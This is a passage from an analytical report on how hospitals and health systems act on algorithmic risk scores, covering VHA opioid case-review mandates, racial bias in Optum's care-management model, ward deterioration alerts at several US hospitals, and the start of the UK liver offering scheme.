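| Average number of risk-mitigation measures | 2.65 | 2.99 | 0.50 more (0.39 to 0.61) |
| Any recorded adverse event | 12.2% | 12.2% | Odds ratio 1.00 (0.88 to 1.13) |
| Opioid overdose | 1.0% | 1.0% | Odds ratio 1.18 (0.81 to 1.73) |
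| Death from any cause | 6.7% | 6.9% | Odds ratio 0.78 (0.65 to 0.94) |

Clinicians rarely reviewed these patients unless they had to. The mandate made reviews much more common and added an average of half a risk-mitigation measure per patient, but it had no detectable effect on recorded adverse events. Falls made up more than half of those events and opioid overdoses fewer than a tenth, so the combined figure is a poor guide to overdoses. Strombotne and colleagues point out that reviewed patients may see VHA staff more often, and staff may then record events that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which could hide a real reduction. This problem affects deaths less, because the VHA's records capture them wherever they happen.

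### The adjusted fall in deaths

The reduction in deaths appears only after statistical adjustment. Without adjustment, the odds of death were 1.04 times as high under the lower threshold, with a confidence interval of 0.96 to 1.13.

A stepped-wedge trial needs adjustment because patients under the new rule enter later than most of the others, and death rates can change over time for unrelated reasons. The researchers therefore compared patients in the same month and adjusted for lasting differences between centres and for patients' characteristics. The raw comparison could also make the mandate look worse than it was, for two reasons. Many patients under the old rule already had scores in the range when the trial opened, while those under the new rule entered later, perhaps after a recent illness had raised their scores. The researchers also stopped following patients under the old rule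 when their centre switched, which left less time to count their deaths.

Even so, the mortality result is weaker evidence than a planned outcome of a randomised trial. The trial's public registration, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of a Veterans Health Administration tool and policy* (2017), lists adverse events as the primary outcome and reviews and risk-mitigation measures as secondary ones, but does not list deaths. The researchers added mortality after the trial had begun and labelled it exploratory. They added no other outcomes, which limits their scope to pick a favourable result. Several of them worked in the VHA office that developed STORM.

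The size of the estimate is another reason for doubt. In a group where 6.7% of patients would otherwise die, an odds ratio of 0.78 lowers the death rate to about 5.3%, or 14 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. In the raw figures, there were about 256 additional reviews per 1,000 patients. If those reviews alone prevented the deaths, they cut the reviewed patients' risk by more than 5 percentage points, which would be about four deaths in five among patients who started at average risk. That is hard to believe of a team meeting and a few additional precautions. At the weak end of the confidence interval, an odds ratio of 0.94, the reviews would need to prevent about one death in five.

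The estimated 14 prevented deaths per 1,000 patients is also more than the 10 per 1,000 who had a recorded opioid overdose. Most of the prevented deaths would therefore have had other causes, unless many fatal overdoses were not recorded as overdoses. The mandate may well have saved lives, but probably fewer than the main estimate implies, unless it also changed the care of patients whom no team reviewed.

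### Stopping opioids

A review could save lives by preventing a doctor from stopping opioids too abruptly. A patient who has taken them for years may then go into withdrawal, suffer uncontrolled pain or turn to illegal drugs. *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* studied more than 400,000 episodes of stable long-term treatment among commercially insured patients. The risk of overdose or suicide events was 1.15 times as high with gradual reduction as with an unchanged dose, a small absolute difference. The study found no clear difference for abrupt stopping, but it had fewer such cases. It also cites a large VHA study in which the corresponding hazard ratios for stopping ranged from 1.7 to 6.8, depending on how long the patient had taken the drugs.

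Li, Barr and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality*, studied the 10,685 trial patients on long-term opioids. Overall, 29.1% stopped taking them and 9.5% died. After adjustment, the mandate lowered the probability of stopping by 11.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 15.3) and the probability of death by 3.3 points (1.0 to 5.6). These results are consistent with reviews keeping patients in care and on treatment, but they do not independently confirm the fall in deaths, because these patients belonged to the same trial.

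Auty and colleagues used the same random dates to study a different group and found the opposite effect on deaths. Their analysis, summarised by Rastegar in *Case Review was Associated with Increased Mortality Among Patients Prescribed Opioids*, covered 28,251 patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder (opioid addiction), of whom 1.4% died within 90 days. The adjusted odds of death were 1.74 times as high under the expanded mandate (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.87), or a little under one additional death per 100 patients. Among patients who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but none afterwards, the odds were 5.87 times as high as in the control group (1.85 to 18.58). Rastegar suggests that doctors may have withdrawn opioids too fast, or that centres lacked the resources to support newly diagnosed patients.

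The larger number is less reliable. Auty and colleagues chose that subgroup after seeing the main result, and a patient who dies within days of a diagnosis has no time to receive another prescription, so some deaths may have caused the apparent withdrawal of opioids. The main estimate also has problems. The researchers classified patients by the rule at their centre on the day of diagnosis, so some patients counted under the mandate may never have had a score that required a review. Review teams may also have diagnosed addiction that other doctors would have missed, which would make patients diagnosed before and after the change hard to compare.

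Both findings could still be true. A review may protect a patient if it leads the doctor to continue a long-standing prescription with better precautions, but it may endanger a patient if it reveals an addiction and the doctor ends the prescription with no addiction treatment to follow. An average over everyone above the threshold would not show this difference.

Local practice varied enough to make that plausible. Hundley, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Orlando Veterans Affairs Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM)*, followed 17 patients whose cases a pharmacist-led team in Orlando reviewed in 2018. After excluding four who died of causes unrelated to opioids within a year, they found that the average daily dose fell from the equivalent of 82.2 mg of morphine to 7.5 mg, a near-total withdrawal not seen in the national analysis by Li and colleagues. With no comparison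 group and so few patients, the study does not establish that the reviews caused the drop. One patient, who started at 496 mg, accounts for almost half of the initial average.

### Why most patients went unreviewed

Seven in ten patients above the lower threshold had no recorded review within 127 days, although the rule required one. Workload is the most likely reason. Rogal, Chinman and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking implementation strategies in the randomized rollout*, surveyed the centres in the trial's first months, when only the top 1% of patients needed reviews. The median centre had 18 patients to review and completed 71% of its reviews. Lowering the threshold to the top 5% would give such a centre about 90 patients to review. If it had reviewed 13 of the original 18, it would have to double its output to reach 30%.

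Strombotne and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion strained clinicians' time. Lack of time was also a pervasive barrier in staff interviews for *Tracking the randomized rollout of a Veterans Affairs opioid risk management tool* (McCarthy, Chinman and colleagues, 2022), which covered 39 centres. Staff also lacked information about the process and feedback on their performance. The score was supposed to determine who got a review, but for most of the newly included patients the team's capacity mattered more.

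The VHA also tested whether a warning would lead centres to complete more reviews. It randomly assigned half of the centres to receive a version of the notice saying that they would have to draw up an action plan and accept outside coaching and oversight if they completed fewer than 97% of their reviews within six months. In the early survey, 11% of the centres that received this warning met the target, compared with 30% of the others. Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool*, likewise found that patients were more likely to get a review at centres that had received no warning. The warning had no apparent effect on adverse events or deaths.

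The result is only weak evidence that oversight backfires. Rogal and colleagues note that some regional managers imposed their own oversight on all their centres, which made the comparison less clear, and that the two notices differed only slightly. Still, the result does not suggest that a stricter order would have produced the missing reviews.

Training looks more promising. At some centres, staff had received more one-to-one teaching from pharmacists about pain treatment before the rule began, and these centres had completion rates about 1.4 times as high as the others, though they may already have been more committed to opioid safety. In 2018 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined five VHA facilities and found that some had no access to this teaching and that four of the five lacked the "pain champion" that the VHA required each to appoint in primary care.

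Completion rates also leave open how good the reviews were, and a centre under pressure to reach 97% could get there with nominal reviews.

### A "very high risk" label without a review

Doctors could still see a new label on the dashboard for patients without a review. The label could have helped if it prompted a doctor to supply naloxone or call a patient who had missed an appointment. It could also have done harm if a worried doctor cut the dose without arranging other care. A label can influence doctors even when the underlying number has barely changed, as the "abnormal" flag on prostate tests did.

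The trial cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the review requirement, because the VHA changed both together. Strombotne and colleagues list changes in opioid prescribing after the "very high risk" designation among the possible explanations for the fall in deaths. The reviews alone could explain the additional precautions, because half a measure per patient across the whole group amounts to about two for each additional reviewed patient, which a team could easily arrange. The estimated fall in deaths is harder to attribute to the reviews alone, so the label may have contributed, or the estimate may be too high.

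A third randomised group, with the label but no compulsory review, would have helped settle the question. The VHA no longer has centres with different thresholds to compare, because all had switched by August 2019, and AHRQ still listed compulsory review of the top 5% in January 2022. Researchers could still apply the jump test at 6.09%, comparing centres that review nearly everyone above the threshold with centres that review almost no one above it. If prescriptions or deaths also changed abruptly at the threshold in the centres with almost no reviews, the label would be the likely cause.

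## Care management: automatic selection above one threshold, a doctor's choice below it

A care programme at a large American academic hospital automatically selected the patients with the highest risk scores and prompted doctors to consider many of the others. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the hospital's records from 2013 to 2015 in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Their study is best known for finding that the score was biased against Black patients, but they also tested whether the doctors' choices made up for the bias.

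The programme gave patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, additional primary care appointments and help in coordinating their treatment. Such care is expensive, so the hospital used commercial software to decide whom to consider. Once a year the software computed a risk score for each patient from the previous year's insurance claims. The patient's rank determined what happened next:

- **Above the 97th percentile:** the system automatically identified the patient for enrolment.
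- **From the 55th to the 97th percentile:** the hospital referred the patient to her primary care doctor, supplied information from her records and claims, and asked the doctor to consider whether she would benefit.
- **Below the 55th percentile:** the score prompted nobody to do anything.

Patients below the 97th percentile stayed out of the programme unless a doctor acted. For those above it, the process started without a doctor, and the study's charts label them "defaulted into program".

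Even so, automatic identification did not guarantee a place. About 3% of patients scored above the 97th percentile, but only 1.3% of the sample enrolled, so the programme must have enrolled fewer than half of the patients it identified automatically. Referral to a doctor led to enrolment far less often. About 42% of patients were in the referral band, and at most 3 in 100 of them could have enrolled, even if they had taken every place.

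### How accurate cost predictions produced a racial bias

The bias came from the model's label, which is the outcome developers train a model to predict. Race was not an input. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but insurance claims record costs rather than needs. Sicker people usually cost more, so the developers trained the model to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year.

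Spending also depends on how much care a patient can get. Black patients in the sample had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients on average, but their care cost only 12% more. Among patients with the same number of illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The model correctly predicted these lower costs, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score.

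Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the gap in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble getting transport, time off work and child care, and that doctors' attitudes and patients' distrust of medicine also reduce the care Black patients receive. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialist visits but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which is consistent with getting care late.

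The score was well calibrated for cost in both Black and White patients but badly calibrated for illness, so a hospital that checked only the cost predictions would have found little wrong. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. These counts depend on diagnoses, which a patient with little access to care may never receive, but direct measurements also showed Black patients to be sicker. At the same score, their systolic blood pressure was higher by 5.7 mmHg and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, by 0.6 percentage points.

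Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. To estimate what the share would be without the bias, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally sick. In the simulation, the Black share rose to 46.5%.

That figure measures the disparity, but a better model would probably not reach it. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no model can predict perfectly. It also exchanged patients in only one direction, so it never brought in sicker White patients whom the score had also missed.

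### Changing the predicted outcome

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only the label. They tested each model on patients who were not in its training data and looked at the 3% with the highest scores.

| Outcome the model predicts | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
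|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The patients selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for a smaller share of total costs than those selected by the total-cost model, but almost the same share of avoidable costs. Care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies and hospital stays, so avoidable costs are the more relevant measure of what the hospital would lose by the change. A hospital that cared only about its budget would have had a good reason to choose a model that predicted avoidable costs, which would also have selected more Black patients than the total-cost model.

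None of these labels measures how much a patient would gain from the programme. In the separate case management study described earlier, patients with higher scores gained no more than the others. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that the score underestimated how ill Black patients were, but they did not measure how much a place in the programme would have helped those patients.

### Whether the doctors corrected the score

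Optum, a subsidiary of the insurance and health care company UnitedHealth Group, made the software. According to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" and said the cost model was only one of the elements meant to guide selection, "including, most importantly, the doctor's expertise". If that defence is right, enrolment should be less biased than the score.

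The researchers compared actual enrolment with four simulated ways of filling the same number of places. Two kept the enrolment rate at each percentile of the score and changed only which patients within each percentile got the places. The other two ignored the hospital's score. "Sickest" here means having the most active chronic conditions according to the researchers' own model.

| Who gets the places | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of all costs |
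|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who actually enrolled | 19.2% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Random patients at each score percentile | 18.3% | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| Sickest patients at each score percentile | 26.9% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| Patients with the highest predicted costs overall | 17.2% | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| Sickest patients overall | 29.2% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

The Black share of actual enrolments was only 0.9 percentage points higher than in a random draw among patients with the same scores, a difference of about 12 people in roughly 1,300 enrolments. Obermeyer and colleagues write that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but their test gives a P value of 0.83, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

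The illness figures weaken Optum's defence at least as much. The patients who enrolled had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, and randomly chosen patients with the same scores would have had 3.4%. The enrolment figures show no sign that doctors picked out the sicker patients among those with similar scores, whatever their race, as doctors who know their patients might be expected to do.

Patients with the same score differed a great deal in health, so a reviewer who could identify the sicker ones could have undone most of the harm from the flawed score. Choosing the sickest patients at each score percentile would have raised the Black share from 18.3% to 26.9%, about four-fifths of the way to the 29.2% reached by ignoring the score.

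The doctors were poorly placed to do so. Each doctor considered her own patients and had no ranking of everyone at a given percentile, so she could see that one patient was ill, but not that Black patients across the hospital were sicker than White patients with the same score. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) suggests that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect past undertreatment. Some of the information the hospital gave them also came from insurance claims, the same source as the score. The hospital never asked them about patients below the 55th percentile, who could easily include seriously ill people who had received little care.

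### Why the enrolment figures are not a pure test of doctors

Enrolment also depended on factors other than doctors' judgement. Obermeyer and colleagues mention the patient's primary care practice, nursing home residence and continuity of insurance. If most of the programme's places were at practices with few Black patients, the Black share of enrolment would have been low even if doctors there chose the sickest patients of every race.

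Such eligibility rules seem to have affected who enrolled. Enrolled patients accounted for 2.9% of all costs, compared with 4.4% for a random draw of patients with the same scores. Excluding nursing home residents would remove some of the most expensive patients, and probably some of the sickest. Doctors may therefore have chosen somewhat sicker patients from those who were eligible, without this showing in the cost figures. The gap could also have arisen because the programme lowered its patients' costs.

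The comparison also combines patients whom the system identified automatically with patients whom doctors put forward. It does not measure how often doctors opened the information they received, so a considered refusal counts the same as an ignored message. The hospital's figures support only the narrower conclusion that the whole process, including the doctors and the eligibility rules, left the score's bias almost unchanged. That is still a serious problem for Optum's defence, because patients depend on the result of the whole process.

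### What changed after 2019

When the researchers contacted Optum, the company repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Optum and the researchers then replaced the model's cost label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. In 2019, they hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the software.

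On 25 October 2019, the day the study was published, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth about the product, Impact Pro. According to Government Technology, they told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had found the model "highly predictive of cost". This was true, but it did not answer the criticism, because the accurate cost predictions produced the bias.

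There seems to be no public confirmation that Optum released the corrected version. Ziad Obermeyer, the study's lead author, told the US Senate in February 2024 that it was unclear whether the algorithm was still on the market (KFF Health News, *Senators Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash*). In his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024), he said that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today". He proposed that developers should no longer be able to market cost-prediction models as measures of "health risks" or "health needs".

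Some developers have checked their products for racial bias. Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm, reported no sign of it in two of its models for Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. These models use diagnoses, which should make them less vulnerable to gaps in spending. But Milliman was testing its own product, and it used Medicare claims, which record an illness only after a clinician has diagnosed it, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues also had blood tests and blood pressure readings.

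*Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026) reports that researchers often still use medical spending or visits to measure health. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) re-examines the three outcomes from the 2019 study and presents AEquity, a method for finding the least biased one. The method used the records of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. If it works as well elsewhere, a hospital could compare possible labels on a small sample before it buys or builds a model.

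Hospitals can also change who reviews the flagged patients. Mark Sendak describes a system at Duke University in *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), the printed record of the Senate Finance Committee's 2024 hearing. Algorithms identify patients at high risk of complications from chronic diseases, and a specialist reviews each case and sends recommendations to the patient's primary care doctor. The organisation responsible for the patients' care pays for the specialist's time, which many of the VHA's review teams lacked. Sendak said the arrangement had lasted more than eight years, but he gave no figures on how often specialists disagreed with the algorithms or how patients fared. The specialists review only flagged patients, so they can't identify patients the algorithms missed.

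Medicare may soon make such systems more common. Obermeyer (2025), in *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, told a House committee that Medicare's new ACCESS payment model would implicitly reward health systems for using AI in chronic care, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would relax its up-front requirements for AI devices in the model. Obermeyer, who co-founded Dandelion Health, a company that evaluates medical algorithms, wants regulators to judge AI mainly by how well it predicts outcomes in new and representative data. He adds that only a randomised trial can establish a tool's effect on patients' health. The result of a prediction test also depends on which outcome the regulator chooses. Optum's model would have passed a test of whether it predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, but failed the same test for illness.

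## Deteriorating hospital patients: alerts a nurse screens first and alerts that summon a team

Patients on hospital wards can become critically ill within hours, and staff who look after many people may miss the early signs. Many hospitals have a rapid-response team, a small group with critical care training who come to the bedside when a ward patient gets worse. Traditionally, a ward nurse or doctor calls the team. Hospitals now also use software that recalculates every patient's risk day and night and raises an alert when the risk passes a threshold.

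At Kaiser Permanente in northern California, a remote nurse reads the patient's chart before anyone on the ward learns of an alert. At RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, the software messages the rapid-response team directly. Deaths among high-risk patients fell in both systems, but it is hard to tell how much of the fall the alerts caused.

### A remote nurse reads the chart first

Every hour, Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor software estimates a ward patient's chance of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) describe the response when the estimate reaches the 8% threshold in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*. A remote nurse reviews the chart and contacts the hospital's rapid-response nurse, who assesses the patient and contacts the patient's physician. The physician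 can begin rescue treatment, request an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both. Rapid-response nurses are on duty around the clock and have no regular patients.

Ward staff do not see the score. Clinicians at two pilot hospitals had it on a dashboard, but Kaiser later hid it to limit alert fatigue. The article does not report how many alerts the remote nurses closed without a call, so it is unclear how many they filter out.

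Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals, one after another, between August 2016 and January 2019. The researchers calculated everyone's scores retrospectively, so they could compare patients who crossed the alert threshold at hospitals with the programme and at hospitals where it was not yet running. Patients died within 30 days of crossing the threshold in 15.8% of 15,487 hospital stays with the programme and 20.4% of 28,462 without it. After adjustment for severity of illness, other diseases and the general trend over time, the relative risk of death was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90).

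This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, because for most of the study some hospitals had the programme while others did not. The death rate was also lower after the start date at all 19 hospitals. But the order in which hospitals started was random only for the first three, and depended on geography and the availability of training staff for the rest.

Escobar and colleagues also could not establish how the programme saved lives. Vital-sign checks, treatments and instructions about resuscitation hardly differed between the two groups, though patients in the programme were less likely to die without a referral to palliative care. The researchers accept that a broad change in hospital culture may explain the improvement.

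### A message straight to the team

RWJBarnabas uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with Epic, one of the most widely used electronic record systems in the United States. The index combines 31 items from the record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments, into a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. When the score reaches 60, the start of the red band, the software texts the rapid-response team the main reason for the alert. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the planning group chose to alert the team instead of the bedside nurse or attending doctor to spare the nurse and doctor administrative work and avoid delays.

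In a *NEJM AI* study summarised by RWJBarnabas Health (2026), researchers compared high-risk patients at 11 hospitals before and after the system started, 23,132 in all. Rapid-response activations rose from 25.3% of stays to 37.5%, and deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The adjusted odds of death were 18% lower. Transfers to intensive care did not significantly increase.

Suppression rules stop the software from sending a message for some patients in the red band. According to Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, these are patients who are already receiving intensive or comfort care, or who have had a rapid-response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

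Even if the messages caused the whole increase in activations, they added only about 12 per 100 high-risk stays, and more than 60 of every 100 such stays still had no activation.

Pennic writes that the study proved that the notifications reduced deaths, which is more than a before-and-after study can show. Several other things changed at about the same time:

- RWJBarnabas trained its staff to use the index and added alerts inside the record.
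- It reorganised its rapid-response teams so that a full team was available at all hours, as its chief medical officer, Andy Anderson, says in Southwick (2026), in *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*.
- It introduced a separate sepsis alert and a process for reviewing deaths, according to AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*.
- It was still moving its hospitals to the Epic record system when it tested the index.

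Any of these could save lives without automatic messages. A better-staffed team, for instance, would help patients whom a ward nurse had called about. The researchers credit the combination, and the senior author, Stephen O'Mahony, says the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm".

The two groups of patients may also have differed. The raw odds of death fell by 24%, but adjusting for recorded differences removed about a quarter of that apparent effect, and unrecorded differences could explain more of it. The programme could also have changed which patients counted as high-risk. If newly trained nurses recorded vital signs more often, the software had more chances to detect a brief rise above 60. That would add healthier patients to the later group and lower its death rate even if the programme helped no one.

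The size of the effect is another reason to doubt that it came entirely from the extra visits. An 18% reduction in odds would lower the death rate from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or 33 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. There were 122 additional activations per 1,000 patients, so more than one in four would have had to prevent a death to account for the whole effect. Because of the messages, the team may also have arrived sooner for patients it would have seen anyway, which would make a reduction this large easier to believe.

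### Patients on either side of 65

A study at Stanford Hospital came closer to measuring what an alert does. It used the same index, but at a score of 65 the software alerted the patient's own nurse and physician. They were to meet briefly, go through a checklist of possible causes and agree on what to do if the patient got worse. They did not have to take any particular action.

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, analysed this arrangement with regression discontinuity, the method behind the jump test, but looked for a jump in patients' outcomes instead of their treatment. Patients whose scores peak at 64 or 66 are nearly alike and share the same wards, staff, training and record system. If outcomes change abruptly at 65, the alert is the likely cause, because it is the one thing that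 also changes there. The general improvements that confound the RWJBarnabas comparison would affect patients on both sides of 65 equally.

The four wards admitted 9,938 patients, but the main estimate depends on the 963 whose highest score was within seven points of the threshold.

| Outcome during the stay | Change at the threshold, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid-response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest (main outcome) | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
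| Any of these, or death | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |
| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid-response call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

The researchers ran the same analysis on patients whose scores the software had calculated but shown to no one, and found no significant jump at 65. This makes it less likely that some quirk of the score produced the result. The estimate of the alert's effect is imprecise, with an interval that nearly reaches zero and includes it when the analysis includes patients more than nine points from the threshold. The study was far too small to show whether the alert prevented deaths.

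The score also changes during a stay, so Gallo and colleagues had to use each patient's highest value. An alert that worked might stop a patient's score at 67 when it would otherwise have reached 80, and she would then count among the patients just above the threshold. The researchers expected any such distortion to hide some of the benefit, but it could also exaggerate the benefit if the patients whose scores stopped at 67 were mainly those whom early treatment had helped. They found no bunching of scores just above 65, which suggests that the problem was small.

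Stanford counted a rapid-response call as a bad outcome, while RWJBarnabas reported a rise in such calls as a sign that its system was working. Each choice fit the hospital's goal, since Stanford wanted the patient's own nurse and doctor to act before she needed the team, and RWJBarnabas wanted the team to arrive sooner. Fewer calls at Stanford therefore need not mean healthier patients, because a doctor who is already at the bedside has less reason to call the team.

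### Whether there is time to screen

Reading the chart first takes time, and the delay matters more when the warning comes late. Kaiser's model predicts deterioration up to 12 hours ahead, and its alerts do not require an immediate response. The Epic index may give much less notice. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. At a high-risk threshold of 54, the Epic index gave a median warning of one hour before a patient died on the ward or moved to intensive care, counting missed deteriorations as zero warning. RWJBarnabas's threshold of 60 would have given no more warning, because a patient's score cannot reach 60 before it reaches 54.

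The Epic index also discriminated slightly less well (AUROC 0.808) than the National Early Warning Score (0.829), which is free and which a nurse can calculate without a computer. Edelson has ties to the company behind eCART, the top-ranked score, but that conflict has little bearing on how the Epic index compares with the National Early Warning Score.

Screening is also affordable only if enough hospitals share the cost. Kaiser's remote nurses cover 21 hospitals, and Escobar and colleagues doubt that many others could afford the arrangement.

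The mortality results give no reason to prefer either route. RWJBarnabas's 18% reduction in odds is a reduction of about 14% in risk, close to Kaiser's 16%, and the two studies used different scores, thresholds and definitions of death. Randomised evidence is scarce and mixed. According to Escobar and colleagues' summary, Kollef and colleagues randomised individual patients and sent the alerts to a rapid-response team. Patients with alerts left hospital sooner, but deaths and transfers to intensive care did not change. The trial was much smaller than Kaiser's study. NEJM Journal Watch describes a more encouraging trial, which randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. The software looked for patterns in what nurses wrote in the record, and 0.55% of patients died in the units that used it, compared with 0.95% in the others. Early warning can apparently save lives, but this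 trial tested a different kind of score.

### Directing attention and choosing treatment

If a patient's score at RWJBarnabas rises from 59 to 60 and nothing else about her changes, the software sends an alert to the team's phones unless a suppression rule applies. Her drugs, fluids and place on the ward stay the same until a clinician decides to change them. By the swap test, the score determines which patients the software brings to the team's attention, and at most informs what the team does on arrival.

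This arrangement is safer than one in which a score selects the treatment. An unnecessary visit does the patient little harm, and someone examines her before treating her. The score's task is also easier, because it only has to identify patients worth examining, not those who would benefit from a particular drug.

Attention can still lead to treatment, because a critical care team at the bedside may order tests and transfers that a ward doctor would not have ordered. The available figures show no sign of overuse, since transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly at RWJBarnabas and fell at Kaiser. A visit can also lead to less aggressive care, as Kaiser's palliative care referrals suggest.

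Patients below the threshold get ordinary ward care by default. Ward staff can still call the team themselves, as they did before the software arrived, but they risk treating the absence of an alert as reassurance. Kaiser's threshold catches 49% of deteriorations. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients* (Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues, 2021) describes a validation in which the index, at Stanford's threshold, caught only 20% of the events that took place 6 to 18 hours later.

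### What false alarms cost other patients

The same validation covered 6,232 hospital stays, with 152 rapid-response calls or unplanned transfers to intensive care. About one in five flagged patients went on to have such an event, so the threshold would have produced roughly 30 correct warnings and 120 false ones, and missed about 120 events. Stanford told its clinicians the one-in-five figure but hid the exact score, because the index was too inaccurate to rank patients within the high-risk group. Holdsworth and colleagues had clinicians judge whether each alert was relevant before calling the others together.

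At Yale, only 14.5% of Epic scores at or above 54 were followed within 24 hours by a death on the ward or a transfer to intensive care. Rapid-response nurses at four of the seven sites were receiving mobile alerts and may have prevented some deaths or transfers, but most of the other high scores were probably false alarms. Edelson and colleagues warn that false alarms could divert nurses and intensive care beds from patients who need them more.

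The Duke Institute for Health Innovation reports that one charge nurse at Duke University Hospital receives 8.7 automatic notifications a day. At its sister hospital in Raleigh, where the procedure is similar, nurses read the chart, see the patient, decide whether to call the rapid-response team and write a note. If each notification took half an hour, responding at Duke would take more than four hours a day. Many notifications concern the same patients. There were 3,966 for 1,437 hospital stays, even though the software pauses for six hours after each one. Duke plans to set the notification thresholds at a third hospital partly by how much work its nurses can take on, so whether a nurse visits a patient there will depend partly on staffing.

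Of the three systems, only Kaiser has published a check for harm to other patients. Among 504,889 stays in which the patient never crossed the alert threshold, the adjusted relative risk of death with the programme running was 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02). At the upper end of that interval, the programme would have caused about 0.8 deaths among these patients for every 1,000 ward stays, while preventing an estimated 3.0 among patients with alerts. Patients who never crossed the threshold went home slightly more slowly, at 0.98 times the previous rate (0.97 to 0.99). This adds an hour or two to a typical stay and may be unrelated to the alerts.

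That reassurance applies to a programme with a screening nurse and dedicated response staff. A hospital that sends every alert to a team with other duties could do worse, and neither of the other studies would have detected this. The RWJBarnabas study reported results only for high-risk patients. At Stanford, if alerts drew nurses away from patients who scored 64, those patients would have fared worse, and their harm would have appeared in the comparison as a benefit to patients who scored 65.

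## Donor livers in the United Kingdom: a score that ranks patients nationally

In the United Kingdom, a score determines which patient gets the first offer of most livers from donors who die of a brain injury. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that manages organ donation, introduced this system, the National Liver Offering Scheme, on 20 March 2018. When such a liver becomes available, software ranks patients from all seven transplant centres. The top-ranked patient's surgeon can decline the liver but cannot give it to another patient.

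Before 2018, a liver usually went to the centre whose zone the donor died in, and the team there chose the recipient. Most centres favoured patients with the most severe liver disease, according to NHS England's *Schedule 2*, a specification for transplant services. A patient's chances therefore depended partly on who else was waiting at the same hospital.

Centres still choose the recipients of livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. Such livers carry about twice the risk of graft failure, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force since October 2025. These livers accounted for about a quarter of the transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years.

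Patients whose livers have suddenly failed, those who need several organs and some others have priority over everyone the score ranks. The software assigns each remaining liver at random to one of two lists. With 90% probability it goes to the main list, for patients with chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, a cancer that starts in the liver. Otherwise it goes to patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, whom the scheme ranks by waiting time. On the main list, the software considers patients within 20 kg of the donor's weight, takes account of blood group, and ranks the patients by their Transplant Benefit Score.

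### Predicting what a transplant adds

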